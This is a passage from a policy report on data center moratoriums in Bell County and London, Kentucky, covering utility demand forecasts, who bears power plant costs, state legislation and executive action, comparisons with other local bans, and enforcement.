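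Knuckles traces the strength of the reaction to an older dispute over the Middlesboro tannery, which opened beside Yellow Creek in 1890. Workers there used chromium, a metal that can be toxic, to turn hides into leather. The city's sewage treatment plant could not handle the tannery's waste, and the pollution reached the creek.

The water in Yellow Creek changed color and stank, and fish died. Researchers found chromium, zinc and fecal matter in the creek and much less aquatic life than before. In 1980, residents formed Yellow Creek Concerned Citizens, which circulated petitions and went to many public meetings. People who did not live beside the creek called the members troublemakers and disgruntled former workers.

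Environmental law worked slowly, so the residents sued for trespass and nuisance, two much older kinds of claim. Trespass covers putting something on another person's land, and nuisance covers interfering with how that person uses it. Knuckles does not give the verdict or any settlement, but he writes that the creek improved, though too late for some of the people who had fought for it. State and federal officials later investigated and monitored the tannery property. The EPA lists it in its database of hazardous sites, but not on the National Priorities List, which is for the sites that most need long-term cleanup.

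Knuckles makes the connection to the tannery himself. He does not report that anyone brought up the tannery at the courthouse in June, and the petition does not mention it. The connection is plausible, though, because many families in the county remember the creek and how officials and employers told them not to worry.

The tannery comparison is a poor guide to pollution, and Knuckles himself says that a data center is not a tannery. Data centers don't treat hides with chromium. Their wastewater contains minerals and treatment chemicals, and a true closed-loop system releases very little of it. A data center's hum also stops when the operator turns off the fans, while metals from a tannery can stay in creek mud for decades.

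The comparison with Yellow Creek works better for public water and sewer systems. The creek became so dirty partly because a small city accepted waste that its sewage plant could not treat. A data center with evaporative cooling could also overload a small water or sewer system, though the results would be less poisonous. Bell County can check for this risk beforehand by comparing the data center's daily needs with what its water and sewage plants can handle.

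The residents of Yellow Creek could do little about the tannery until after it had caused damage. Neighbors of a noisy data center could bring a nuisance claim, but by then the building would be standing and they would be paying lawyers to fight a much richer company. This is probably the best reason to ask for studies and a binding agreement before construction. Some of the people who fought the tannery depended on it for work, so people with questions about the data center do not necessarily want to keep jobs out.

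### Concerns in London

Nothing similar seems to have happened in London. City leaders told LEX 18 they were concerned about infrastructure and local resources. They did not mention noise, traffic or property values, and did not say whether "local resources" included water.

The only public comment LEX 18 reported from the August 3 meeting was about ambulances. A resident feared that emergency crews would respond more slowly if the city gave up its Certificate of Need, the state permission to run an ambulance service. Mayor Tracy Handley defended the change and said the city's existing arrangement was illegal.

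London's residents may well share Bell County's worries, but without a site they can't identify a particular road or stream that would be affected. To learn how a data center might affect its neighbors, the council could start with Wolfe County, where officials could measure the nighttime noise at Campbell's house, including the low-pitched sound that dBA readings give less weight.

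## How much electricity the project would use, and who would pay

If Murray's data center drew all of the 360 MW he said was available nearby, around the clock, it would use about 3.15 million megawatt-hours a year. At EPIC's rate of 80,000 homes per 100 MW, 360 MW would power 288,000 homes. That is about 29 times as many as Bell County has and more than half the number of customers Kentucky Utilities serves in the state (545,000).

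The rate is only a rule of thumb. Niemeyer (2026), in *Utilities report as many as 30 data centers under discussion in Kentucky*, equates 3.5 gigawatts with the use of more than 2 million homes. At that rate, 360 MW would supply a little over 200,000 homes. A data center would also average less than its maximum, because operators reserve power for busy periods and for servers they haven't installed yet. But even if the project averaged 80 percent of its maximum, it would use about 16 times as much electricity as all the homes in the county, based on Niemeyer's lower figure.

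Spare capacity near a site usually means that the lines and transformers there could carry more power, but someone still has to generate it. In 2025, LG&E and KU expected 1,875 MW of new data center demand by 2032, Utility Dive reported. They asked regulators to approve two gas-fired units of 645 MW each, largely to meet that demand. The Public Service Commission approved the units in October 2025, on the condition that the utilities not build them if the demand does not develop. That demand depends on projects like the one in Bell County.

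### How the utility rates projects

LG&E and KU keep a list of companies that might build or expand in their territory, and they give each project a stage and a probability. They report on the list to the commission every 60 days, along with their progress on one of the gas units. The July 31 report, LG&E and KU's *Mill Creek Unit 6* (2026), has 29 data centers:

| Stage | Utility's estimate of success | Data centers | Combined demand (MW) |
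|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 10% | 12 | 5,870 |
| Suspect | 20–30% | 8 | 2,345 |
| Prospect | 50–65% | 4 | 2,350 |
| Imminent | 80% | 5 | 1,022 |
| Announced | 95–100% | 0 | 0 |

A project becomes "announced" when the company has made a formal public decision and signed a contract, according to a hearing log from the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2025). No data center had reached that stage. "Imminent" means the utility has finished studying the site and the equipment needed, so the customer has the information to make a decision. The requirements for the lower stages are less clear. Liz Pratt, the utility's spokesperson, told Niemeyer that every stage depends on "specific, observable actions and commitments", but she explained only "imminent".

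Byron Gary of the Kentucky Resources Council doubts the percentages. At the 2025 hearing he asked a utility witness whether staff chose a project's stage based on conversations with the company, and he later told Niemeyer that the ratings seemed to be "business judgments" without an objective basis. The commission was also troubled that the utility had offered no evidence for the probabilities it gave to individual projects, according to EPIC's longer report to the legislature.

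The utility's record comes from much smaller projects, so it doesn't settle whether a data center this large would be built. From 2025 to June 2026, 131 projects reached the announced stage, and 113 of them were already in service. But all 131 together needed only about 284 MW, less than the single data center Murray has in mind. Large data centers can also fall through. In July 2025, Bevington, a utility witness, acknowledged that the developer of the Oldham County project had withdrawn.

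The utility uses these ratings to justify building power plants, so if the percentages are too high, it could build plants it doesn't need. In the same testimony, it expected 1,870 MW of data center demand out of a possible 5,700 MW. Multiplying the July 2026 figures by their probabilities gives roughly 3,000 to 3,600 MW.

### The Pineville project

The 360 MW Pineville project is one of the five "imminent" data centers and accounts for more than a third of the demand at that stage. The utility won't confirm that the project is Murray's, but it almost certainly is, because it has the county seat's name and its size matches the figure he gave.

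Pratt told Niemeyer that the utility had completed a transmission service request, which establishes whether the high-voltage lines can carry the load. The project also had a signed reimbursement agreement. The July report does not give its terms, but such agreements normally require a developer to repay the utility for work done on the developer's behalf. The project still had no tenant agreement, which the utility wanted before moving on to a contract for electric service.

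None of these steps requires the county's permission, so the utility can list a project as "80 percent likely" even when it is illegal to build. Pratt referred questions about zoning and permits to local officials.

The 80 percent figure is best read as an estimate from before the ban. The list in the utility's July 31 report is dated June 29, and the report generally covers the period up to June 30, two days before the fiscal court's final vote. Niemeyer took the report as a sign that the utility thought the project was still moving forward. The utility could have added a note about the moratorium in July but did not.

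The utility's details about Pineville may not be reliable. Its two points about talks with the end user and the start of substation construction repeat word for word what it wrote about a 525 MW project on Camp Ground Road. Just above them, the utility wrote that Pineville was only "beginning discussions" of a tenant agreement. Both points may be true of both projects, or someone may have copied the text from one entry to the other. Niemeyer's account of the Bell County site mentions cleared land and old mining equipment but no new substation.

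The July rating is not the latest, because the utility has reported on its projects since then. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's (2025) docket for the gas unit lists a fourth update on September 30 and answers to regulators and environmental groups on November 11. In August, Burris described the moratorium as "effectively pausing" the project.

### How a data center's costs reach other bills

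Kentucky utilities must serve any customer in their territory who meets the conditions for a connection. When a utility builds equipment to serve a customer, it asks the Public Service Commission to let it recover the cost through its rates, plus a return for its shareholders. If the commission agrees, customers pay over the life of the equipment, which EPIC puts at 20 to 40 years for a power plant. All of the utility's customers share the cost unless a contract or special rate assigns it to the data center.

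The substation is the easiest cost to assign because it serves only one customer. LG&E and KU promise in *Powering Kentucky’s Growth, Together* that new customers pay for equipment that is on their property and serves only them. The reimbursement agreement for Pineville presumably requires this.

Deciding who should pay for shared power lines is harder. The utility argues that all customers benefit from wider improvements to the grid. For example, it expects a $28.4 million upgrade for a Louisville data center to make service more reliable for nearby homes. EPIC accepts the principle and compares such an upgrade to widening a public road. But a utility can describe almost any new line as an improvement for everyone. The better test is whether the utility would have built the line at that time without the data center, which takes an engineering study to determine.

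Power plants cost far more than either. The commission approved about $2.8 billion for the two gas units, or roughly $2,170 per kilowatt. At that price, 360 MW of generating capacity costs about $780 million. The actual cost will probably be higher, since the utility reported in July that the first unit was costing more than estimated.

If the utility built this capacity for a data center that never opened, the bill would be $78 million a year, using the common rough assumption that paying for a plant costs about 10 percent of its price each year. Divided equally among the 981,000 electric customers of LG&E and KU, that is about $6.60 a month each. Households would pay less on average because factories and other businesses use much more electricity per customer. The other data centers on the list could multiply the amount.

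Customers are already paying some of the costs of the expected boom. Niemeyer reported that LG&E and KU, expecting demand to grow, are keeping open a coal-fired unit they had planned to retire and charging customers for it.

Bell County's moratorium can keep data center fans away from residents' homes, but it can do little about electricity costs. KU's customers there help pay for the company's power plants even if the data centers are in other counties, just as customers elsewhere would help pay for a plant that served Pineville. Only the state can decide how to divide those costs.

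### The special rate for very large customers

The utility's main answer is a rate called Extremely High Load Factor Service, for customers with very large and steady demand. LG&E and KU (2025) proposed it, and the commission has since approved it. These customers sign a 15-year contract and pay for at least 80 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. A data center that reserved 360 MW would pay for at least 288 MW. It would also have to pay for the utility's studies in advance, which discourages developers who aren't serious about building.

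This protection compares well with the rules in other states. Ohio's largest utility requires payment for 85 percent of the reserved power, but for only 12 years. Virginia's new rate runs for 14 years and requires a minimum payment of 85 percent for power lines but only 60 percent for generation.

Other customers could still have to cover some of the costs. A gas plant can take up to 40 years to pay off, so a large customer could leave after 15 years with much of the cost outstanding. Unless the utility found another large customer, the remaining customers would have to pay the rest. The minimum payment also leaves up to 72 MW of a 360 MW reservation uncovered. A well-known technology company could easily afford the minimum bill, but a subsidiary with few assets might go bankrupt, which is why EPIC emphasizes collateral.

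Nobody had signed a service contract for the Pineville project by the end of June, and the 15-year commitment won't protect anyone until someone does. By June 30, the utility had spent $43.4 million on the first gas unit, about 3 percent of the expected $1.4 billion, and it planned to sign the main construction contract in the last quarter of 2026. Canceling becomes more expensive after that. Because Bell County's moratorium lasts until the summer of 2028, the utility will have to commit to most of the plant before it can know whether the county will allow the data center.

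If the utility overestimates demand, the commission can refuse to let it charge customers the full cost of a plant, as it did with a generating unit in Trimble County. LG&E got permission to build the unit in 1978, but demand grew more slowly than the company had forecast, and the unit did not open until 1990. The commission decided that customers did not need a quarter of the unit's capacity and left that part of the cost with shareholders. EPIC cites this as evidence that Kentucky's system works. The case shows that the commission has this power, but EPIC admits that the commission rarely uses it, and customers still paid for the other three-quarters of the unit.

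A data center could also lower other people's bills. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, and a customer that buys a lot of power day and night helps cover it. This works best if the utility can serve the data center with existing plants and lines. If it has to build new ones at today's prices, the data center's payments may not cover the extra cost. Gary told Niemeyer that he had seen no firm study showing that they would. His statement does not prove that customers will lose money, but the utility is asking for billions of dollars and should be able to produce such a study.

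### What happened in Virginia

Virginia is the usual cautionary example. Its largest utility serves more than 450 data centers, and projections filed with regulators there show household bills rising by $14 to $37 a month by 2040. EPIC, in its guide for local officials, blames this on the lack of adequate rules when the data center boom began.

EPIC's longer report names data centers as a significant cause, along with a Virginia law requiring utilities to buy renewable power and a system that lets some large customers buy electricity elsewhere. Virginia also guarantees utilities much of their money before a plant is running, while Kentucky regulators can review a plant again once it is finished. The projection therefore can't be applied to Kentucky, and certainly not to a single project. Virginia's data centers use more than 5,800 MW, about 16 times as much as the one near Pineville would.

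Acting early matters in Bell County too. Virginia legislators introduced about 30 bills on the subject in 2025, but most of them failed, and by then customers were already paying for the new lines and plants. Ohio's largest utility stopped connecting new data centers in March 2023, when companies had asked for more than 30,000 MW, and spent over two years on new rules. Developers dropped about half of the requested projects once they had to pay for a formal study. This is a good argument for a pause like Bell County's, although the Ohio utility stopped the connections itself and could rewrite its terms of service in the meantime.

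### The bill that failed

In 2026, Kentucky's legislature came close to passing a bill that would have required utilities to prevent "the subsidization of data center customers by non-data center customers", according to Niemeyer (2026), in *Beshear issues executive order to protect against ‘harmful impacts’ of data centers*. Representative Josh Bray, a Republican from Mount Vernon, supported the bill. It died on the last day of the session, and Bray blamed the Senate.

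This was apparently House Bill 593, which passed the House on March 4, according to BillSponsor's *Kentucky House Bill 593* (2026). It would have allowed utilities to serve data centers only under a contract that met certain conditions. The Kentucky General Assembly's *HB 593* (2026) forbids city-owned utilities, for example, to charge other customers for "any of the costs" of serving a data center or building new infrastructure for it. This ban would have removed much of the argument over who benefits from a new power line.

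The bill had exceptions, including one for service contracts signed before it took effect. Bray plans to file a new version in the first week of the 2027 session. If he keeps that exception, a tenant for the Pineville project would have a reason to sign before the new bill takes effect, regardless of the moratorium.

Senate President Robert Stivers, also a Republican, has written that developers should pay for new infrastructure. The two chambers therefore seem to agree on the principle, but they will have more difficulty agreeing on details, such as whether "infrastructure" includes a share of a power plant.

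### Governor Beshear's order

Beshear's August 6 order, issued without a new law, directs the Public Service Commission to reject any rate increase meant to recover costs that a data center has caused. It also directs the state's Energy and Environment Cabinet to refuse permits for data centers that would harm air, water, protected wetlands or other natural resources. Developers must give the cabinet an energy plan explaining how they will meet their needs without raising other people's bills. According to the Kentucky Association of Counties, Cabinet Secretary John Lyons said the plans would help the commission judge later requests from utilities.

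The instruction to the commission is the weakest part of the order. In the Hoptown Chronicle's *Does Beshear’s data center executive order have ‘teeth’ without state law*, Kent Chandler, a former chair of the commission, doubts that the order has any legal weight there. He says state law requires rates to be "fair, just and reasonable", and a utility can appeal if the commission does not follow that law. He adds that a recent law gave the commission more independence from the rest of the executive branch. Beshear replied to such doubts that the order is "fully enforceable, and if you don't believe it, watch me."

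The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems. The current chair, Angie Hatton, said the order matches what the commission was already trying to do, and Chandler agreed that it changes little about how the commission divides costs. The governor also appoints the commissioners, which gives them a reason to follow the order. But because the order restates existing policy, it does not close the gaps in the 15-year contract.

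Beshear has more power over permits because the cabinet answers to him. But the Kentucky Resources Council pointed out that officials can still act only within the authority state law gives them. A developer whose project met every legal limit on pollution could challenge a permit denial that rested only on the order.

The order seems to cover the Bell County project. Cabinet spokesperson Robin Hartman told the Hoptown Chronicle that "all related projects — past, present and future" must submit an energy plan. She did not name Murray Industries, and the cabinet was still writing its guidelines for the plans. TeraWulf submitted an 88-page plan eight days after the order, but Murray Industries would have difficulty writing one without a tenant.

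Murray would also need state permits, probably including one for stormwater from the cleared land and one for exhaust from backup generators, and the cabinet could use these to enforce the order. But the next governor could withdraw the order, and Beshear's term ends in December 2027, about seven months before Bell County's moratorium runs out.

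## What the ordinances prohibit, and why they last two years

Bell County's ordinance prohibits the "construction, development, and operation" of data centers of any size for two years. The fiscal court passed it unanimously at a special meeting on July 2. London's Ordinance 2026-16 prohibits new data centers in the city through September 30, 2028. LEX 18 reported that the council passed it 5-1, with Councilman Bruner voting no.

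### Construction bans and application freezes

Bell County's ordinance covers a project from the first site work until the servers are running. "Development" is the important word for now, because crews had cleared land for the Murray project before the vote. The county attorney told Niemeyer that the ban depends on the purpose of the work, so clearing the same slope for pasture would presumably be legal.

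Many other Kentucky moratoriums only stop officials from handling paperwork. Mercer County's applies to applications, Sonka reported, as did the proposal described in the Owensboro Times' *Daviess County Fiscal Court to consider 1-year moratorium on data center applications* (2026). Calloway County, in western Kentucky, gave its draft *Data Center Moratorium* (2026) a first reading on July 15. The draft has "construction" in its title, but its main clause only stops the county from accepting or approving applications. A developer who needed no county permit could apparently still build.

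Bell County's wording avoids this problem, so it suits a county that may have no zoning. But the county needs penalties or court orders to enforce it, because a builder can ignore a ban. The Calloway draft has no penalty section and hardly needs one, since an applicant can't ignore a refusal. News accounts of the Bell County and London votes mention no penalties either.

Bell County may have borrowed its text from Allen County, on the Tennessee border, which acted first, by early June. WNKY's *Allen County pauses data center development for two years* describes a moratorium on the "construction, development and operation" of data centers and data storage facilities. Bell County's ordinance has the same three words in the same order and the same two-year term, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the quoted phrase is the station's summary and may not match Allen County's ordinance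 exactly.

Both counties could also have used an older moratorium as a model. *2026 Resolutions/Ordinances (not published to AM Legal)*, from the City of La Grange, the seat of Oldham County, lists a 2025 moratorium that covers "Data Centers of any size" and data storage facilities. That moratorium lasted only 150 days, so if Bell County copied its two-year term, it more likely copied Allen County's.

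### Definitions and existing facilities

A ban on data centers "of any size" needs a careful definition, since hospitals, banks and schools have server rooms. Calloway County's draft covers only buildings whose "principal and primary use" is commercial computing, and excludes server rooms that support some other business. It names cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence among the covered uses. Daviess County's proposal applied to "large-scale" data centers, which would exclude small server rooms but could lead to disputes over what "large" means.

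Without an exclusion like Calloway County's, Bell County's ban could technically apply to a new server room at the hospital, though the county seems unlikely to enforce it that way. The bigger risk is that a developer could avoid the ban by calling a project something else, such as a cryptocurrency mine or a power plant with computers attached. WNKY's *Edmonson County enacts one-year moratorium on Data Centers, AI Facilities* describes a broader moratorium that also names cryptocurrency mining and "other high-intensity computing developments".

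It is also unclear how the bans treat existing data centers. London's applies to new ones, so an existing one could presumably keep running. Bell County's ban includes "operation", so read literally it would close a data center that was already open. The accounts of the vote don't mention any existing data center, so the fiscal court may not have considered this.

The Calloway draft takes a sensible approach to existing data centers, which could continue to operate and replace their servers but could not add floor space or increase their approved electrical capacity. The limit on electricity is useful because an owner could otherwise put much more powerful equipment in the same building. The draft also protects permits and development rights that a company already holds. The courts would have to decide whether Murray Industries has any such rights.

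### When the bans end

Bell County's moratorium runs until about July 2, 2028, depending on when the ordinance took effect. Allen County's ordinance took effect immediately after its second reading, according to WNKY, while Calloway County's would not take effect until it was published.

London's ban lasts about eight weeks longer than two years, and the city can extend it by up to a year, to September 30, 2029. The two stations that covered the vote disagree on who can extend it. LEX 18 reported that the London Planning Commission can, while WKYT, whose story Z93 Country carried, said the council can.

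LEX 18's account is more likely to be right, because it is more detailed and a reporter summarizing quickly could easily write "the council" for a less familiar body. Only the ordinance's wording can settle the disagreement, though, and the arrangement LEX 18 describes would be unusual. In Ludlow City Council's *Ludlow City Ordinance No. 2026 13* (2026), a draft from northern Kentucky, the planning commission does the study and the council decides whether to extend the 12-month pause.

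The answer matters because voters elect the council but not the planning commission. If LEX 18 is right, London's ban could last more than three years without another vote by elected officials. The council could presumably also lengthen it by passing a new ordinance.

Neither station gave Bruner's reason for voting no. Opponents elsewhere have said moratoriums discourage business, but Bruner may have objected to something narrower, such as the moratorium's length or the extension clause.

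### How other places compare

Two years is long for Kentucky:

| Place | Date of vote | Length or end date |
|---|---|---|
| Oldham County | July 1, 2025 | 150 days |
| Allen County | By early June 2026 | Two years |
| Cave City | May 20, 2026 | One year |
| Daviess County | May 28, 2026 | One year |
| Lexington | June 9, 2026 | October 31, 2027, after an extension |
| Versailles | June 16, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |
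| Bell County | July 2, 2026 | Two years |
| London | August 3, 2026 | September 30, 2028 |
| Mercer County | August 11, 2026 | One year |
| Rowan County | By September 1, 2026 | Two years |
| Winchester | September 1, 2026 | One year |

One year is the most common length. Bullitt County chose it after its judge-executive said that local water and electric systems were already under strain, WDRB reported. Winchester officials wanted time to study the effects and involve residents, according to *Winchester votes unanimously to pause data center development for one year* (Hogsten, 2026). The shortest 2026 pause in the table is Versailles's, at about six and a half months (Searcy, 2026, *Versailles City Council enacts moratorium on data centers through 2026*).

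Louisville doesn't belong in the table because a council committee there set aside a proposed six-month moratorium on June 2, according to Niemeyer's *Some Kentucky counties and cities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026). Four weeks later, the Kentucky League of Cities' *Cities Vary Responses to Data Center Interest* (2026) still listed Louisville among the places with moratoriums. Either the council revived the proposal in June or the league made a mistake.

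Most of the places that chose two years had no developer waiting to build. London had no known proposal, and neither did Rowan County, Barber reported. Allen County's judge-executive, Dennis Harper, told WNKY that the county was preparing "if a data center comes calling". Such places lose little from a long ban, at least in the short term. Cave City, Mercer County and Oldham County each had a developer's plan to consider and chose a year or less. Bell County is the only place in the table that imposed a two-year ban on a project already under way.

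WEKU (2025) reported that Oldham County's fiscal court voted 4-2 for a 150-day pause, after removing a clause that would have exempted an application Western Hospitality Partners had already submitted. The developer withdrew that same month. It had other reasons to leave, including strong local opposition, but the case suggests that even a short pause can affect a developer in a hurry.

Short moratoriums are often extended, however. Lexington's council voted 11-0 on October 8 to extend its moratorium, four months after passing it, according to the City of Lexington. *Another Kentucky city puts pin in data centers* (Czar, 2026) reports that Georgetown's council extended its moratorium through June 30, 2027, while it considered restrictions and a possible ban on hyperscale data centers.

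### Why two years

The news accounts don't explain why either pause should last two years. London's leaders wanted time for study, and Bell County's fiscal court was responding to residents' complaints. Knuckles, a columnist who was not speaking for the court, writes that the county now has two years "to demand answers".

Harper came closest to explaining the length. He told Niemeyer that Allen County passed a 24-month ban after watching the "headaches" that a hyperscale proposal had caused in neighboring Simpson County. He hoped the ban would protect the county "until we get everything in line to see where we want them". That explains why the county would wait until the rules are ready, but not why writing them should take 24 months.

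Bryan Smeathers, a Daviess County resident who opposes large data centers altogether, argued more directly for a long pause, saying one year was too short to find out how they affect health and the environment. He is right about health, but two years would probably also be too short, because researchers would have to follow people living near data centers for many years to detect most chronic diseases. But a county can measure noise and check its water supply in a few months.

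The state legislature's calendar is a better reason for the two-year length, although no official in either place is known to have cited it. In 2026, the legislature passed no law on the environmental or financial effects of hyperscale data centers, and it doesn't meet again until January 2027. Lawmakers had at least one detailed proposal, a bill that would have created a special review permit for "high intensity technological infrastructure" and defined a public report, sealed by a licensed engineer, on a project's effects.

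Both bans cover the state legislature's 2027 and 2028 sessions. The 2027 session is short and must end by March 30, and most laws take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns. A local government could therefore see any new state rules by spring 2027 and still have more than a year to write its own. A one-year ban passed in July 2026 would end only days after those state laws took effect.

The 2028 session is twice as long and can run until April 15, so most of its laws would probably take effect in mid-July. Bell County's ban would end about two weeks before that. A developer could use the gap to start work under the old rules, unless lawmakers made the new ones effective immediately or the county extended its ban. London's ban would avoid this gap, perhaps by chance, because it would last about 11 weeks beyond mid-July.

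Two years also gives a small government time to find help. Lexington has a professional planning staff, while Bell County has fewer than 23,000 people and a shrinking tax base. If Bell County has no zoning and wants it, officials would have to form a planning unit, prepare a comprehensive plan and draw a map before they could put data centers in a particular zone. That could easily take more than a year.

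The least flattering explanation is that officials wanted the developer to give up, which would end the Murray project without a vote to reject it. The fiscal court may not have intended this, but Murray's warning had made clear that it could happen.

### The case for a shorter pause

Several Kentucky governments wrote rules in much less than two years. Bowling Green's commission passed data center rules on June 16 without a moratorium. It also rejected a six-month review period by a 3-2 vote, according to WNKY's *Bowling Green approves data center regulations, rejects six-month review period*. Mercer County's planning and zoning page shows that the fiscal court gave a data center zone its first reading on September 8 and scheduled the second for September 28, less than seven weeks after it passed the moratorium. The planning commission had already held three public meetings, so the whole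 process took longer than the time between those dates.

Lexington's council gave final approval to its zoning measures on October 22, less than five months after its pause began (Czar, 2026, *Lexington council advances new data center zoning rules, extends moratorium to 2027*). The planning commission has 60 days from the start of a request to make a recommendation on the separate data center zone. London could follow similar steps.

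A shorter ban also makes officials return to the subject. Dozens of people spoke at a public hearing before Lexington's council extended its moratorium. A council with a two-year ban can ignore the issue for 18 months and then have to extend the ban because it has no rules ready.

The industry objects that moratoriums drive away investment. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Niemeyer that they "send a signal that the area is closed for business", including to companies that have nothing to do with data centers. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his claim about other companies needs evidence, since a sawmill owner has little reason to fear a ban on server buildings. But data center companies can build elsewhere. EPIC says that Ohio lost business when its largest utility froze new connections, and that the freeze hurt developers who had acted in good faith,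 though it gives no figure for the loss.

Andrew Owen, who chairs the Louisville committee that set the six-month proposal aside, called a moratorium an "absolute last resort" that the council could still use later. Holding it in reserve works only if officials can act before a developer gains a legal right to build. That is harder in Kentucky because an ordinance usually needs two readings, though Cave City held its final vote two days after residents packed a special meeting.

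London's two-year ban is hard to justify solely by the work of writing rules. The city has the staff and legal structure to write them within a year, and it could have extended a shorter ban if needed. But it also loses little by waiting, because no developer is known to be interested. Bell County has a stronger case for two years if it is starting without zoning, but it also has more to lose by waiting. A one-year ban with a deadline for draft rules would have given Murray's possible tenant a reason to stay in contact, but it might have left the county unprepared in July 2027.

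### What the time could produce

A moratorium study needs someone responsible for finishing it. The Calloway draft lists 17 subjects, including private wells, prime farmland, insurance and the combined effects of several data centers, but it sets no deadline and assigns the whole study to the fiscal court. Ludlow's draft is better because it has a named planning commission review the effects, decide which zones are suitable and write proposed amendments for the council. Allen County expects officials and consultants to look at utility capacity and what similar-sized communities have done. LEX 18 and Z93 Country mention no assigned author or due date for London's study.

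Bell County could start with questions that don't depend on the unnamed tenant. Its water and sewer systems have a known capacity, and an engineer can measure nighttime noise near the site while it is quiet to give the county a baseline. The developer would have to answer other questions. EPIC advises officials to ask what a company would pay if it canceled or shrank a project after others had built infrastructure for it, and to get the answer in writing before they publicly support the project.

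The next step would be permanent rules. *Fiscal Court gives final approval to data center regulations* (Baumgardner, 2026) reports that Warren County's rules, adopted in June, set minimum distances of 1,500 feet from residential districts and 500 feet from property lines. They also require closed-loop cooling and decommissioning (taking the facility out of service). If Bell County has no zoning, it could not copy the 1,500-foot rule as written, because it would have no residential districts to measure from. Bowling Green's version would work better because it also measures the 1,500 feet from houses. In a narrow mountain valley, though, such a rule could exclude almost every usable site.

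According to KLC, Bowling Green also requires applicants to provide written proof from utilities that serving the data center would not harm service to other customers. The same rule would suit Bell County. It protects the supply of power and water, though it does not determine who pays for new power plants.

### The model ordinance

The Kentucky Resources Council's model ordinance could save both governments a lot of drafting. Its main version combines a new zoning class with a conditional use permit, so a developer might need two approvals, one to rezone the land and another for the project. Ashley Wilmes, the group's director, told WUKY that the permit should be one that "really maximizes public input".

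The permit is the more flexible of these controls. A zone sets general rules for every data center, while a board can attach conditions to a permit after it hears about a specific building and its neighbors, such as quieter fans on the side nearest a house. But a small-town board may have to judge technical evidence from a company with far more money and expertise. Setting noise and water limits in the ordinance itself would leave less to negotiate.

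Simpson County has taken a similar approach. WNKY's *Simpson County moves to regulate data centers amid development debate* describes a proposal to limit where data centers can go and require more oversight. Judge-executive Mason Barnes said the county could not ban them outright but could require developers to get a conditional use permit.

London could adopt the model's main version because it has a board of adjustment to hear permit cases, while Bell County could use the version for counties without zoning. In LEX 18's *Program attorney for Kentucky Resources Council pushes for data center transparency*, Byron Gary described the model as "not the strictest regulation possible" but one meant to cover as many aspects of a project as it can. Residents who want no data center would probably find it too permissive.

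The fiscal court in Garrard County, south of Lexington, gave a first reading to an ordinance regulating data centers instead of imposing a moratorium. Judge-executive Chris Elleman said the county could not impose one because it had no planning and zoning, according to the court's July 13 minutes (Garrard County Fiscal Court, 2026). If Elleman is right about the law, Bell County's ban could be open to legal challenge, and replacing it early with permanent rules would be safer than waiting until 2028.

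### Woodford County's permanent ban

The strictest option is a permanent ban, which Woodford County's fiscal court passed unanimously on September 8 in an ordinance that also bans landfills and large battery storage systems. No company had proposed a data center there. Judge-Executive James Kay told Niemeyer that residents were universally opposed and that he did not want regulations that developers could search for loopholes. Kay also wanted to avoid a fight like the one over annexation in Burgin.

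Niemeyer cites a National League of Cities tracker that shows only about a dozen permanent local bans nationwide in 2026. Charlie Castlen, the judge-executive of Daviess County, doubts that a county can "outright ban a business", and Barnes agrees.

Woodford County's reasons don't apply as well to Bell County. Kay was protecting some of the state's most valuable horse farms, while the Murray site is old coal land in a county that badly needs jobs and tax revenue. Bell County's residents also seem less united, since even a critic like Knuckles thinks the project might belong there if it can pass close scrutiny. London could ban data centers more easily because it has no project to lose, but it would give up possible tax revenue before studying the question.

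Woodford County's ban is permanent, but a later fiscal court could repeal it, and Kay said the community could reconsider if data centers became cleaner and less intrusive. If officials do nothing, Woodford County's ban stays in force, while the bans in Bell County and London expire.

### Progress by December 2026

Neither London nor Bell County is known to have begun a formal study, held a hearing on permanent rules or published a draft by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of inaction, because small governments can do a lot of preparation without press coverage. London has a head start, because it could add a section on data centers to the zoning ordinance it drafted in 2025.

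Local elections could affect the pace. Kentucky voters chose new fiscal courts and city councils in November 2026, and the winners take office in January. London's council seats are up for election again in November 2028, about five weeks after the ban is due to end, so members may have to decide on an extension or permanent rules during a campaign. If Bell County's fiscal court has neither adopted rules nor extended its ban by July 2028, Murray Industries could resume work under the local rules that applied before the ban.

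## Whether the moratoriums can be enforced and survive in court

The first test of Bell County's ban came within a month, on Friday, July 31, when Tom Wright, who owns a construction company in Pikeville, went to look over the Murray site before moving equipment there. He told Niemeyer that Dale Murray had asked him to clear brush and do "some site work". A resident at the site told Wright about the moratorium. Wright said he didn't want to haul in machinery only to "get run off".

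Emily Diaz, the neighbor and critic of the project, argued that more clearing would break the ban because all of Murray's work there had been for the data center. County Attorney Chris Douglas, however, thought a violation depended on the purpose of the work. He said he had been in touch with Diaz and the sheriff's office. Murray Industries' chief legal officer, Gregory Jackson, did not answer Niemeyer's calls and emails, so the company's explanation is missing.

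### Proving what the work is for

To enforce the ban at this stage, the county has to show what the owner intends. Wright's account only partly helps, because he knew about the data center project but didn't recall whether Murray had told him specifically what was planned for the site.

Better evidence would be a grading plan that shows the outline of the buildings, or a contract that names the project. The county could also cite Murray's statement to a crowd in June about what he wanted to build. Diaz thought Murray would be "extremely hard pressed" to claim a sudden interest in clearing the land for another reason, and she is probably right about large-scale grading. Cutting brush is more ambiguous, because owners also do it to keep land accessible. The county would be foolish to stop work that protects the streams, such as repairing silt fences.

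How much proof the county needs depends on what it asks for. A criminal penalty would require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. For an injunction, a court order to stop work, the county would normally have to show only that its account was more likely true than not. An injunction would also be more useful, because a developer planning to spend billions could treat a small fine as a business expense.

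The substation would be a harder case than the clearing. A utility could say it was building its own equipment, not a data center, and the legislature's index to the state planning law lists an exception for public utility facilities. That exception limits local zoning, but it is unclear whether it would protect a substation from a ban the county passed under some other power.

There was no public sign of a citation, an injunction or a lawsuit over the site work by early December 2026, though Bell County gets little news coverage. The ban may have worked simply because a neighbor told a contractor about it, but a quiet site could also mean that Murray was still looking for a tenant.

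### City limits and county lines

It is unclear whether Bell County's ban applies in Pineville and Middlesboro. Counties usually leave land use inside a city to the city. But under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Additional powers of fiscal courts*, a county ordinance with penalties applies throughout the county, including its cities, unless another statute provides otherwise or a city has its own ordinance on the subject that is at least as strict. The fiscal court must send the mayors a copy of the county ordinance.

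A penalty clause could therefore extend the moratorium to both cities. But if a court decided that the moratorium was a zoning rule, the state planning law would apply instead, and the ban would probably not apply inside the cities.

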